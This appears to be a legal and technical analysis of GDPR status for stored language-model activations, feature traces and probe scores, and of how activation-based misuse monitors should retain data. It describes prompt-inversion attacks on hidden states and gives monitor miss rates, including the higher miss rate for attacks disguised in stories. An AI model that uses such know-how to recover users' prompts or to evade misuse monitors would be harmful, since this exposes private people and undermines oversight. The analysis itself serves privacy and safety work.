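| Provider: hidden states without account numbers, from prompts that name people | Yes | Yes, by recovering the text | Yes | Fairly firm |
| Independent evaluator: hidden states from a closed model, without weights | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain |
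| Independent evaluator: hidden states from an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, if the prompts identify people | Yes | Fairly firm |
| Provider: feature traces only | Yes | With an account number, yes; without, probably | With an account number, yes; without, probably | Firm with, moderate without |
| Provider: probe scores only | With an account number, yes | With an account number, yes; a bare score, no | With an account number, yes; a bare score, probably not | Firm with, fairly firm without |
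| Provider: feature counts over many users | Not if the groups are large | No | No | Fairly firm |

A file of hidden states stored under an account number relates to the account holder through its content. The EDPB's view is that content includes a person's actions as well as their characteristics, so even a request to convert ounces into grams is a record of something she did. Because the account identifies her, the file is personal data even if the provider never recovers any text from it.

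Stored activations are still personal data for a company that keeps the account numbers in another department. In *EDPS v SRB*, the SRB staff who processed the comments couldn't see who had written them, but the comments were still personal data for the SRB because the SRB as a whole had the names. A safety team that sees only random file numbers is in the same position if its company can match those numbers to accounts.

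Removing account numbers from stored activations doesn't protect people named in the prompts. Suppose a manager asked the chatbot to write a final warning to Daniel Okafor at the Leeds depot, who had missed nine shifts. Even after deleting the manager's account number, the provider has the exact model weights, so it can recover the prompt from the activations and identify Okafor by his name and workplace.

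Under the EDPB's rule, a dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, so a large set of stored activations is hard to keep anonymous. Even if only one conversation in 10,000 identified somebody, a million conversations would identify about a hundred people. The provider could try to remove the activations from those conversations with a detector like the one Goodfire built for Rakuten, but such a detector misses some names.

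The provider can also identify people by matching activation files to conversations. Anyone who has the text of a conversation and the same version of the model can recompute the hidden states and look for the file that matches. Deleting the account number from the activation file does very little to prevent this while the provider keeps the text under that number, which in the woman's case is for 30 days. After that, her short message probably wouldn't identify her, though a long conversation that mentions someone's town, job and children's ages might.

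Whether stored activations are personal data for an outside evaluator without the weights depends first on its role, and only then on its technical abilities. If it tests a detector on the provider's instructions, it is probably a processor. The EDPB would then judge the activations from the provider's position, so they would be personal data for the evaluator too. *Anonymisation After SRB*, in the newsletter digidata, lists AI evaluation services among the businesses that this rule could cover even if they can't identify anyone. The UK regulator's guidance, quoted in *Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025), is similar in that a recipient's own perspective counts only if the recipient isn't a processor or joint controller.

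The table's uncertain answer applies to an evaluator that decides for itself what to study and how. Without the weights, it can't run a search such as SipIt, but training a translator like Dong and colleagues' takes only sample prompts and their hidden states. A provider supplies both if it lets the evaluator submit test prompts and returns the activations, which would be useful for many evaluations.

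The evaluator's report to the provider can also contain personal data. An evaluator might report that "file 4,117 shows signs of suicidal intent", and the provider may be able to look up who wrote the file. If it can, the information is personal data for that transfer and, indirectly, for the evaluator under the CJEU's rule on onward transfers. The EDPB's example of a hospital and an independent research institute is different because the data never go back to the hospital.

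In one of Brännvall and colleagues' scenarios, a company trains a model on a telecom operator's data inside a secure environment. The company's staff have defined roles, the system logs what they do, and they can't bring in outside data. The data may be anonymous for the company even though they remain personal for the operator. An evaluator that worked under similar restrictions, with no weights or sample activations, would have a good argument that it holds anonymous data. It would probably have to prove this, because Stalla-Bourdillon reads *EDPS v SRB* as putting the burden on whoever claims that data are anonymous.

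If the model is open-weight, the same evaluator can download the weights and search for the prompts that produced the files. If it doesn't know which layer the files come from, it can try each one. The files are personal data for the evaluator if any of the prompts identify someone, and in a large collection some almost certainly will.

The answer is less firm if the provider has modified the model and kept the new weights to itself. Luo and colleagues' search did badly on the middle layer of a fine-tuned model when they had only the original weights. An evaluator who has hidden states from the middle of such a model may be closer to the position of an evaluator with no weights.

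**Feature traces.** A feature trace stored under an account number is personal data even if nobody could reconstruct the message from it. The label "pregnancy and prenatal care" next to an account number is a readable statement about the account holder or something she discussed. The record is still personal data if the label is wrong, because personal data include assessments of people, and a mistaken assessment can do as much harm as a correct one.

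Without the account number, the evidence is less certain. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to recover text from traces, but a provider that has the text can run it through the model and SAE again and find the matching trace. The labels may also identify someone to a person who knows the context, as with the pregnant shift worker at the northern warehouse. A long trace is almost certainly unique, so it fails the EDPB's No Record Isolation criterion, though that alone doesn't identify anyone. An outsider who has only feature numbers from a private SAE is in much the same position as an evaluator without weights.

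A probe score that is attached to an account and can lead to a warning or suspension relates to the account holder through its purpose and effect. The EDPB regards data clearly used to evaluate or influence a specific individual as a simple case that needs no technical analysis.

A single score stored on its own is much harder to link to a person. If a provider stored one score for each of a million conversations, and scores could take about 15,000 values, an average of 67 conversations would share each value. A rare high score might be unique, but even that wouldn't reveal who wrote the message. If the provider also stores the exact time of each score, however, it can check its server logs to see who was using the model at that moment. Storing a separate score for every token is also riskier, because anyone able to recompute the scores can use a series of 1,000 to identify the text.

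**Counts over many users.** If 412 users triggered a pregnancy feature last week, someone who sees that total learns no more about any one of them than if she had been left out and the total were 411. The count is therefore anonymous unless someone can isolate her because the group is small or by subtracting one total from another. The count can be anonymous even if the provider keeps the individual traces, but the traces themselves remain personal data.

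### Text, meaningless numbers, or something in between

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that companies should have the same data-protection obligations for activations as for the raw prompt. By their theorem, the model preserves everything in the prompt, so when an attack fails, the information is still there and a better attack might find it. The law also doesn't usually let a company escape its duties by changing a file's format. A medical letter, for example, is still personal data after a clinic compresses it.

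The experiments support this view for someone who has the exact weights and a hidden state for every token. They support it less well when only the last state is kept, because Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. The view doesn't apply to a lone probe score. The theorem shows that a state almost certainly belongs to one prompt, but the legal test is whether someone is reasonably likely to identify a person. Even text isn't always personal data. If a provider stores "What is the boiling point of water?" with nothing to show who asked, neither the question nor its hidden states identify anyone.

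Others might reply that activations are abstract numbers with no meaning outside the model that computed them. The 2,071st entry of a hidden state isn't a code for illness, and another model would represent the same sentence with entirely different numbers. Luo and colleagues found that even the weights of a closely related model can be useless for an attack. Someone who steals the activations but doesn't have the right model can't use them in practice, so it seems odd to say that they hold a woman's medical history.

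The company that stores activations usually runs the model too, so that description fits a thief better than it fits the company. HmbBfDI distinguished model weights from encrypted text because no key can restore the training set from the weights. For hidden states, the model comes close to being such a key. Nikolaou and colleagues also point out that HmbBfDI's argument is about training data in a model's weights, not the hidden states computed when someone uses the model.

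Stored numbers can also affect people directly, even if no human can read them. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested a way to store facts about a user as changes to a model's activations, so that the model acts on them later. According to the paper, such a store raises the same questions of consent, inspection and deletion as any other memory of a user. In some tests, a simple version made the model recall a dislike as a like. A user could therefore be treated wrongly because of a record that neither she nor the provider's staff could read.

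The case law and the experiments best fit the view that whether stored activations are personal data depends on who holds them. Someone with the right model weights may be able to read a file that is useless to someone without them, and *EDPS v SRB* allows the file's legal status to differ for each holder too.

Some privacy advocates read the judgment differently. *When data relate to us*, by the campaign network EDRi, says that identifiability depends on "what anyone could reasonably do with the information". This is difficult to reconcile with the CJEU's statement that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person". But EDRi reasonably worries that companies will call data non-personal simply by claiming they can't identify anyone. The rules on processors and onward transfers prevent only some of this.

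If a file's status as personal data depends on who holds it, that status can change while the file stays the same. For example, a developer might publish the weights of a previously closed model. Anyone who had kept activations from that model could then try to recover the prompts, including evaluators who had correctly treated their files as anonymous until then.

### Do the precedents on weights, face templates and hashes carry over?

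The EDPB's opinion on model weights looks at what someone could extract from them. That is also the right test for activations, but the answers differ because an activation file comes from one conversation. Nolte and colleagues argue that if someone can retrieve personal data from a model, the model itself is personal data, and that even downloading or uploading it counts as processing. Someone who accepts this for weights should accept it more readily for hidden states. But one can agree with HmbBfDI that weights aren't personal data and still think that the woman's activations are.

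Face templates show that a vector can be personal data even if nobody can turn it back into a photo, which supports the conclusion about feature traces stored under an account number. But companies compute templates to recognise people and usually store activations for other reasons, so the special rules on biometric data mostly don't apply to activations. They might if a provider used activations to recognise banned users by their writing style, because the definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, and Song and Raghunathan showed that embeddings can help match sentences to their authors.

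Hashes are the closest precedent for stored hidden states, because an attacker recovers the input from either one by guessing and checking. The EDPB treats a dataset as plainly not anonymous if it contains pseudonyms that someone can easily reverse. Hidden states are easier to attack than a hash of the same text, because an attacker who has a hidden state for every token can confirm the prompt one token at a time instead of having to guess all of it at once.

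Someone without the model's weights can't compute the hidden state of a guessed input to check it against stored activations, just as an outsider can't check guesses against a hash that includes a secret key. After *EDPS v SRB*, such a hash may be anonymous for the outsider but not for whoever holds the key.

### Holders who don't intend to recover the text

The EDPB gives little weight to a safety team's lack of interest in reading anyone's messages, even if sincere, partly because outside circumstances can force a holder to identify someone. For example, police investigating a threat might obtain an order requiring the provider to recover a prompt. What the holder could gain matters only when weighed against the resources the attack would take.

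Recovering the text of one conversation from stored activations takes modest computing time, but recovering a whole archive takes a lot. Nikolaou and colleagues needed about nine minutes on one GPU to recover a 10-token prompt from a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the time per token stayed the same, a 1,000-token conversation would take about 15 hours, and a million such conversations would take one GPU more than 1,700 years. A provider has many GPUs and could probably use a faster method. It also doesn't need to recover the whole archive, since the EDPB counts an attack as successful if it identifies a single person.

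A contract that forbids inversion makes some difference, but the EDPB doesn't treat it like a legal ban. It wants such safeguards to be "reliable, verifiable and enforceable", and notes that the parties can revise a contract or ignore it. An evaluator with an open model could run the search on its own computers without the provider finding out, so a promise not to do so adds little. The promise adds more in a secure environment that logs every program the evaluator runs.

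Lawyers disagree with the EDPB about how much contracts should count. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the UK regulator is more pragmatic and accepts that contracts play a role when an organisation releases data under controlled conditions. digidata thinks the draft undervalues contracts combined with audits, monitoring and separate storage of keys. This criticism seems fair for an evaluator that lacks the weights, because a contract can stop it from asking for sample activations. The criticism is less persuasive when the evaluator already has everything it needs.

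### Leaks to someone who has the weights

The EDPB gives an example of a holder that can't assume people will obey the law. A media company wants to anonymise data and share them with a public authority. The company keeps the identifying information on servers with outdated security, and hackers have attacked the company before. The shared data are anonymous for the authority, but not for criminals who could intercept them and break into the servers.

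If a provider stores activations and model weights on the same systems, one break-in could expose both. Storing them separately helps if the model is closed. If the model is open, anyone who steals the activations can already get the weights, so the provider has to prevent the leak or make the activations less revealing.

Even careful holders have to allow for leaks. In another EDPB example, a research institute with state-of-the-art security still assumes that its table of patient data might leak at some point over a long period. It can treat the table as anonymous because the likely recipients wouldn't know which patients were in it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to hidden states from an open model if the prompts contain full names, because a thief can recover the text and read the names.

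It is unclear how far the courts will follow the EDPB on this. Stalla-Bourdillon observes that the CJEU focused on the expected recipient in *EDPS v SRB* and didn't consider people who might get the data without permission. Lewis Silkin questions whether the EDPB's long list of possible attackers goes further than *Breyer*, which excluded means that are practically impossible. If the courts took a narrower view, an evaluator with files from a closed model would have a stronger case that they aren't personal data in its hands. A provider's own hidden states would still be personal data, because the provider can identify people itself.

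### People who never used the model

The manager's prompt relates to both the manager, whose request it records, and Okafor, whose absences it describes. The EDPB recognises that one piece of information can belong to several people's records, and the CJEU similarly held in *Nowak* that the examiner's comments related to both the examiner and the candidate.

Account numbers are therefore a misleading guide to whose data an archive contains. Okafor may have no account, so a search for his name in the list of users would find nothing, even though the provider could recover it from the manager's file. Removing account numbers protects the people who typed the prompts but not the people they wrote about.

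The privacy risk depends partly on who is named in the prompt. If a user asks for a summary of a president's public speech, the hidden states reveal little about the president that isn't general knowledge. They may reveal something about the user's interests, if the provider can tell who the user is. The risk is greater when the prompt names a private person, because it may contain facts about them that aren't recorded anywhere else.

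### Methods that improve after the data are stored

When a new method turns anonymous data back into personal data, the holder is responsible for how it handles the data from then on. The EDPB also expects holders to consider technological developments they can reasonably foresee, so the injectivity theorem is relevant even where no attack exists yet. A provider that keeps only the last hidden state of each prompt can't safely assume that nobody will learn to recover more from it.

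Feature traces require similar caution, because the lack of a published attack may mean that recovery is hard, or only that few people have tried. Brännvall and colleagues recommend checking a re-identification test on cases where the answer is known, and reporting the smallest leak it can detect. A provider could do this by running an attack on traces from its own test prompts. If the attack fails on those too, its failure on users' traces is very weak evidence that recovery is hard.

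digidata asks several questions that the draft leaves open, including how often a holder must reassess its data and who is responsible after the data have been passed on. They matter for activation archives because a recipient may not hear about a new attack, and the original provider may no longer know who has copies. An evaluator that deletes its files when a project ends avoids most of this difficulty. One that keeps them for years may find that they have become personal data, with no account numbers to help it find the people concerned.

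## What does this mean for safety monitoring that reads activations?

A company that runs a probe on an identifiable user's messages is processing personal data, even if it deletes the activations a moment later. Its other obligations under the GDPR depend mostly on what it keeps. A monitor can stop a harmful reply without saving activations, and saving them for other purposes, mainly to train better probes and investigate incidents, is harder to justify.

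### How the monitors work

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The version they chose for further tests computes a weighted average score for every window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so a short harmful request still stands out in a very long prompt. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompt, but it misses more disguised attacks than the language model does.

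| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Combining the two methods produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed systems in which a probe checks traffic first.

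In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues described a cyber-misuse monitor that scores every token read or written by Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The monitor found 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test set, while another language model, Kimi K3, found 72.7% by reading the text. The monitor also flagged 5.4% of the set's harmless conversations, many of which resembled attacks, and 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users. With one extra GPU for the monitor's probe, Beam's output slowed by 0.6%.

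Undercurrent, Khatri's open-source library, can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe scores each activation before the model continues and can stop the reply. An asynchronous probe reads from a queue, which holds 32 activations by default, while the model continues. In both modes, the library leaves activations out of its logs, and by default it also removes prompt text before sending a log to another server. An operator can still write a probe that saves everything it receives, as the library's training example does.

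### Four storage designs

A company can score activations and discard them, keep the scores, keep the activations of flagged conversations, or keep everything. The sizes below are for a conversation of 18,600 tokens, the median in Alfano and colleagues' training data. Their probe reads 5,120 numbers per token from one layer, or about 10 KB per token at two bytes per number.

| Design | What remains | Size per stored conversation | Main use |
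| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score and discard | Nothing, or a record that the monitor stopped a reply | Almost nothing | Blocking harmful replies |
| Keep scores | One score per token or per conversation | 2 bytes to 37 KB | Spotting repeated misuse, checking the probe |
| Keep flagged activations | Hidden states of suspicious conversations | 190 MB | Investigations, retraining |
| Keep everything | Hidden states of all conversations | 190 MB | Retraining, new detectors |

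Even if a monitor keeps only flagged activations, most of them can come from people who did nothing wrong. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 94% of the harmful ones and flags 0.56% of the rest would flag 94 harmful conversations and about 5,600 harmless ones in every million. More than 98% of the archive would then come from innocent people, many of them probably security professionals and students.

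A company often doesn't need to save every activation while it still has the text, because it can run the text through the model again. Alfano and colleagues, for example, got their training activations by rerunning recorded conversations through Beam. Once the company deletes the text, it can't replace the saved activations, and this is also when users are most likely to believe that their data is gone.

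Some monitors may also produce feature logs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes that read SAE features outperform probes that read raw activations when little computing power is available at run time. A company that already computes features for its monitor can log them with little extra work, along with readable labels for subjects the monitor was never meant to detect.

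### Reading and discarding

The GDPR's definition of processing includes collecting, using and erasing data, with no exception for data that exist only briefly. British courts considered a similar design when Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over facial recognition. The police scanned faces in public places, compared them with a watchlist and almost immediately deleted the templates of people who didn't match. The courts accepted that the police had processed Bridges's biometric data despite the rapid deletion, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that their use of the system was unlawful.

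A company that discards activations immediately therefore still needs a legal basis and a privacy notice, but it avoids most of the later work because it has no archive to secure, search or erase.

The company that decides to run the monitor is usually the controller for it. The EDPS warns that the AI industry's terms "provider" and "deployer" don't correspond to the GDPR's "controller" and "processor". An AI provider may be a processor when it answers questions for a hospital's staff and a controller when it scans the same questions to enforce its own rules.

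### Legitimate interests

Most companies would probably rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. Asking for consent would defeat the purpose of misuse detection, because attackers could refuse. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, set out the three conditions a company must meet to rely on this basis.

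The company must first have a legitimate interest. Preventing cyberattacks clearly qualifies, and training a detector for them very likely does too. "Future research" is too vague, because nobody can judge whether the data are necessary for it.

The processing must also be necessary, so the company must have no less intrusive way that could reasonably achieve the same result. Scoring activations with a probe easily meets this test, because a probe has to read them. Keeping an archive for training is harder to justify. The EDPB tells companies that scrape the web to consider synthetic data first, and the same principle of data minimisation applies to user data.

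Evidence on whether synthetic data are enough is mixed. Goodfire's SAE probes for Rakuten transferred from synthetic to real messages much better than other probes, but they detected details such as names and addresses, which are fairly easy to imitate. Cyber misuse seems harder to imitate. At a strict threshold, Alfano and colleagues' monitor caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic conversations but only 72.7% of harmful conversations from deployment, even though more than half of its training conversations came from deployment. This supports using some real conversations, but not keeping activations from every user when a sample of text would do.

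Finally, the users' interests must not outweigh the company's. A single score that is deleted within seconds has little effect on most people, while a permanent archive of recoverable conversations could do serious harm if it leaked. Users' reasonable expectations also matter, so a company that promises to delete chats after 30 days would struggle to defend keeping the hidden states from those chats for two years. Noise and aggregation can count as safeguards to the extent that they work against a capable attacker.

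Users can also object to processing that relies on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the user's interests. Blocking attacks probably qualifies, but training an SAE on one person's conversations probably doesn't, since the SAE would be nearly as good without them.

The rules may become looser. The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus contains a new Article 88bis, which would expressly let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) says that providers often do this already, but that its legality is disputed. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. In noyb's *AI*, Max Schrems calls the change "digital expropriation". *AI* argues that the article would almost automatically put AI companies' interests above users' rights and add no real safeguards.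 Until the institutions agree on a text, companies must still apply the existing test.

### Purpose and storage limits

The GDPR requires a company to specify its purposes when it collects data and to use the data later only in ways compatible with those purposes. Checking a message for misuse is closely connected to answering it. Using the message to improve the misuse detector is less closely connected but probably still compatible. Using the stored data to study which users might buy a subscription would almost certainly be incompatible.

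The CJEU decided a similar case about the Hungarian internet provider Digi in 2022. After a technical fault, Digi had copied customer data into a test database and didn't delete the copy once it was no longer needed. A hacker found the database and told the company. The CJEU held that copying data to run tests and fix errors can be compatible with the original purpose, but that keeping the copy after the tests breaches the limit on how long data may be stored.

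Activations saved for training a probe are in much the same position. The company may be able to justify keeping them during the training run, but once the probe works, it needs a new reason. The possibility of training another probe is a weak reason if the company can recompute the activations from text it still lawfully holds. A team that wants to prepare for unknown kinds of misuse has a real need, but it can't say when that need will end, so it would have trouble defending a retention period.

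### Notices, impact assessments and account bans

A privacy notice should tell users that the company reads the model's internal activations to detect misuse, what it keeps and for how long, and whether the results can affect their accounts. Khatri also recommends that operators disclose what they monitor. The notice doesn't have to reveal the exact detection threshold, because doing so would help attackers. People who are only mentioned in prompts are harder to inform, but the GDPR allows an exception when contacting them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

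The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Monitoring millions of private conversations almost certainly requires one if the company keeps activations or uses scores to ban people. Even a company that discards everything would be wise to do an assessment, because it would have to justify its choice of probes and thresholds. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the pending reform would streamline these assessments.

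Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Stopping one reply probably isn't significant enough, but banning a user could be, for instance if a freelance programmer loses the tool she works with. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The court treated the deactivations as automated because the staff involved had made only a symbolic contribution.

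A reviewer who approves every ban in five seconds would not help a company much. The reviewer needs to see the conversation and have enough time and the authority to reject the probe's result. Review is also necessary in practice when more than 98% of flags are false. The GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the user can then demand human review and contest the outcome.

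A company that buys scores from an outside firm should also be careful. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, but an early Council draft dropped the changes, as EDRi noted.

### Health and other special-category data

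The GDPR bans the processing of special-category data unless one of a few exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. The ban also covers sensitive facts that someone can infer from ordinary ones. Case C-184/20, which the CJEU decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required certain officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The declarations went online with the name of the person's spouse or partner. Together, the two names can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the CJEU held that publishing them was processing of special-category data.

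Two later judgments make the rule more relevant to activation monitoring. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. It added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacy, the court treated online orders for medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else.

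On this reasoning, a self-harm probe creates health data whenever it gives an identifiable person a high score, even if the score is wrong. A feature log that contains "Pregnancy and prenatal care" under an account number does too. A cyber-misuse score by itself normally says nothing about health. But the hidden states behind it do if the user mentioned an illness, so an archive of all activations would contain a great deal of special-category data that nobody asked for. (A cyber-misuse flag raises a different problem. The GDPR also restricts data about criminal offences, and it is unclear whether a private company's suspicion counts.)

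Few of the exceptions fit well. Explicit consent works for volunteers who donate conversations for training. National or EU law can permit processing for a substantial public interest or for research, but the company must be able to cite such a law. The exception for legal claims may cover individual disputes, but it can't cover an archive of everyone's chats.

The EDPB suggests that the CJEU's 2019 judgment in *GC and Others* may help web scrapers that collect some sensitive data by accident despite filtering for it. The CJEU applied the ban on processing such data to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", since Google can't check every page before indexing it. A safety monitor that discards activations could make a similar argument. The argument is much weaker for a provider that deliberately saves everything, knowing that users discuss their health.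 The Digital Omnibus may help such companies, because a discussion paper from the Council of the EU mentions a new exception for special-category data, and White reports that the Council's final position includes safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training.

### An access request

Suppose the woman who told a chatbot about her multiple sclerosis asks the provider for all the personal data it holds about her. The provider has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. It has to search for her conversations, scores, flags, feature traces and any saved hidden states, including copies that a processor holds for it.

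Finding a user's hidden states can take a lot of work. Goodfire explains that, in its own collection system, the software that runs large models splits long prompts into pieces, so one document's activations arrive in several batches with different metadata. Engineers have to record which token and text each activation came from. If the safety team keeps this record, it can find her files through her account. If it mixed them into a training set without keeping a record, it may be able to show that it can no longer tell which are hers. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra information just to identify someone, but she can supply some herself, such as the date and wording of her message. The provider could then recompute the hidden states and look for a match.

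Daniel Okafor, whose manager asked the chatbot to write him a final warning, has no account. While the provider still has the text, it could search for his name. Once the text is gone, it would have to run an inversion attack on everyone's files to find him, invading the privacy of millions of people to answer his request. A regulator would be unlikely to demand this. That is still uncomfortable, because the provider would be holding data about him that he has no practical way to see.

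When the provider does find the woman's files, it has to decide what to give her. In a 2023 case about the Austrian credit agency CRIF, the CJEU held that a copy of personal data must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction. Several megabytes of decimals are faithful but not intelligible. The provider could reasonably send her:

- the original text, if it still exists
- each probe score, with its date, what the probe detects, and whether the score led to any action
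- the labels and strengths of the features in her trace, rather than just their numbers
- a plain description of any stored hidden states, with the files themselves if she wants them

It is unsettled whether the provider must also decode the hidden states. A search such as SipIt could recover her exact words, but that would reconstruct a message the provider had promised to delete. The sensible course is to explain this and let her choose. The provider shouldn't answer with an Activation Oracle's guesses, because these tools make up details such as names.

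She can also ask for corrections. If a label wrongly describes her as pregnant, the provider has to deal with the error. Without the text, the provider can't check why the feature was active, so it should delete the label or the whole trace.

### An erasure request

If she then asks for erasure, the provider must delete the hidden states, traces and scores along with the text, except any it still needs for an exempt purpose such as a legal claim. It must also tell anyone it sent the files to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

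The harder question is whether she can demand changes to a probe trained on her conversation. Let w be the list of weights in a simple linear probe. If plain gradient descent trains the probe from zero, the result is

$$w = \sum_{i} c_i\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here x̄ᵢ is the average hidden state of training conversation i, and cᵢ is a number that depends on how wrong the probe was about that conversation during training. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of the users' own activations. With one training conversation, w points in exactly the same direction as its average hidden state. With 50,000 conversations and 4,096 weights, nobody can work backwards to the individual averages from w alone. (Optimisers such as AdamW, which Kramár and colleagues used, don't follow the formula exactly.)

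Larger probes can store more about the conversations they were trained on, but still not much. Alfano and colleagues' probe has 349,697 parameters and was trained on 52,387 conversations. At 16 bits per parameter, it has an average of 107 bits per conversation, enough to specify about six tokens. The probe could still have memorised a little about a few unusual conversations, so the average isn't enough to show that the probe is anonymous for everyone.

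An SAE can hold far more. One with 32,768 features for Llama-3.1-8B has about 268 million parameters, which take up 537 MB, as much as the text of 134,000 short conversations. Training fits these parameters to millions or billions of activations, and an SAE learns patterns that recur, so it would be more likely to memorise a text that appears many times than a message someone sent once. But size alone doesn't show whether anyone could extract personal data from the SAE, so the provider would have to test for this, as the EDPB asks developers to do for models.

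If a probe or SAE passes such a test, the provider can keep it after deleting the woman's activations. If it fails, the provider may have to retrain it, which is often realistic for a probe. Khatri's toxicity probe took about four minutes to train on a laptop, and almost all of that time was spent computing the activations. Retraining a probe for a very large model takes more computation, because the model has to process all the training text again. The provider should also delete the old version, since comparing the old and new weights could reveal something about the person whose data was removed.

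A regulator can sometimes make a company delete models that were trained unlawfully. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over its use of customers' photos for face recognition, and had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos. The order didn't depend on whether anyone could recover a photo from the models.

### Records that the AI Act requires

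Companies must also keep some records, but few of these duties are reasons to store activations. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. Providers and users of these systems must keep the logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk. Cornelißen notes that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review.

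Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Developers that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice also promised to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. The duty can provide a legal basis for keeping relevant evidence from a particular incident, but not for keeping every user's activations in case an incident happens.

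Investigators often need records about the company rather than its users. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out what went wrong, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, its instructions and settings, and who had approved it, none of which requires hidden states.

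Ojewale and colleagues want such records to be tamper-evident, so that nobody can secretly change them after an accident. That conflicts with erasure if the log contains personal data. A provider can avoid most of the conflict by giving each event a random number in the permanent log and keeping the user's details in a separate file that it can delete. A hash of the user's message would be worse than a random number, because someone could guess the message and check whether its hash matches.

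Some investigations need activations, such as those into whether a model internally represented a request as dangerous before complying. The investigator can usually recompute them from the text and the model version. If the company is about to delete either, it can preserve the activation files from that incident alone.

### Intrusion and covert profiling

Supporters can argue that probes intrude less than the alternatives. Without a probe, staff or another language model would have to read the messages. In Kramár and colleagues' combined system, a second model reads about 8% of messages. A probe also only answers a fixed question, whereas a model that reads the text could write a summary full of private details. If the company discards the activations, a probe reveals less about a user than almost any other kind of monitoring.

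This advantage is smaller during development, because a person or a model has to read and label real messages before a probe can learn from them. To label Alfano and colleagues' training data, a language model read whole conversations and answered a series of questions about each passage.

Critics can fairly reply that probes make covert profiling easier. Companies can already use language models to infer a user's age or health from text, often more accurately than from activations, but doing this for every message is expensive. A probe removes most of that cost. Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with virtually no extra computation. An engineer who has connected one probe can add another for pregnancy or political views with a few lines of configuration, and users would see no difference in the replies. Khatri's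 documentation discourages covert surveillance and the inference of sensitive traits, but the software doesn't prevent either.

The two arguments are compatible, because a probe makes each check less intrusive but also makes it easy to run many more checks. Whether users are better off depends on how many probes a company runs, what they detect and what the company stores. An outsider can't determine this from the model's behaviour, so the company needs internal controls. Undercurrent's configuration file helps because it lists every probe and the layers and tokens each one reads. A privacy officer could require approval for each change to the file, and an auditor could compare the file with the privacy notice.

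On balance, a probe that scores activations for cyber misuse and then discards them is easier to defend than having a model read every message. Most of that advantage disappears if the company keeps all the activations, because it then holds the equivalent of the text.

### A retention plan for one monitor

A hypothetical provider runs a chatbot that handles a million conversations a day. It deletes the text after 30 days and uses one probe to detect cyber misuse. The probe flags about 5,700 conversations a day. A language model reads those and passes the worrying ones to trained staff, who decide whether to ban users. The GDPR doesn't set retention periods for this data, so the periods below are judgements that the provider would have to justify in its impact assessment.

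| Record | Kept for | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | Until the probe has scored them, at most one minute | Scoring |
| Scores of unflagged conversations | 24 hours, then only daily totals | Checking that the probe works |
| Flagged conversations that a reviewer clears | 7 days after the decision | Correcting mistakes |
| Flagged conversations awaiting review | 30 days at most | Review |
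| Confirmed misuse: text, score, model and probe versions | 12 months after the ban | Appeals, legal claims |
| Serious incidents: documentation, with users' details removed where possible | 5 years | Incident duties |
| Training text from volunteers, testers and synthetic sources | 12 months | Retraining |
| Activations computed from that text | Until the training run ends, at most 14 days | Retraining |
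| Log of probes, thresholds and approvals, without user data | 5 years | Audits |

The woman's message about her diagnosis would get a low score, and the provider would delete the activations from it within a minute. If she asked for her data the next week, the provider would send her the text and explain that a monitor had checked it. After 30 days, the provider would have nothing left of the message to find or erase.

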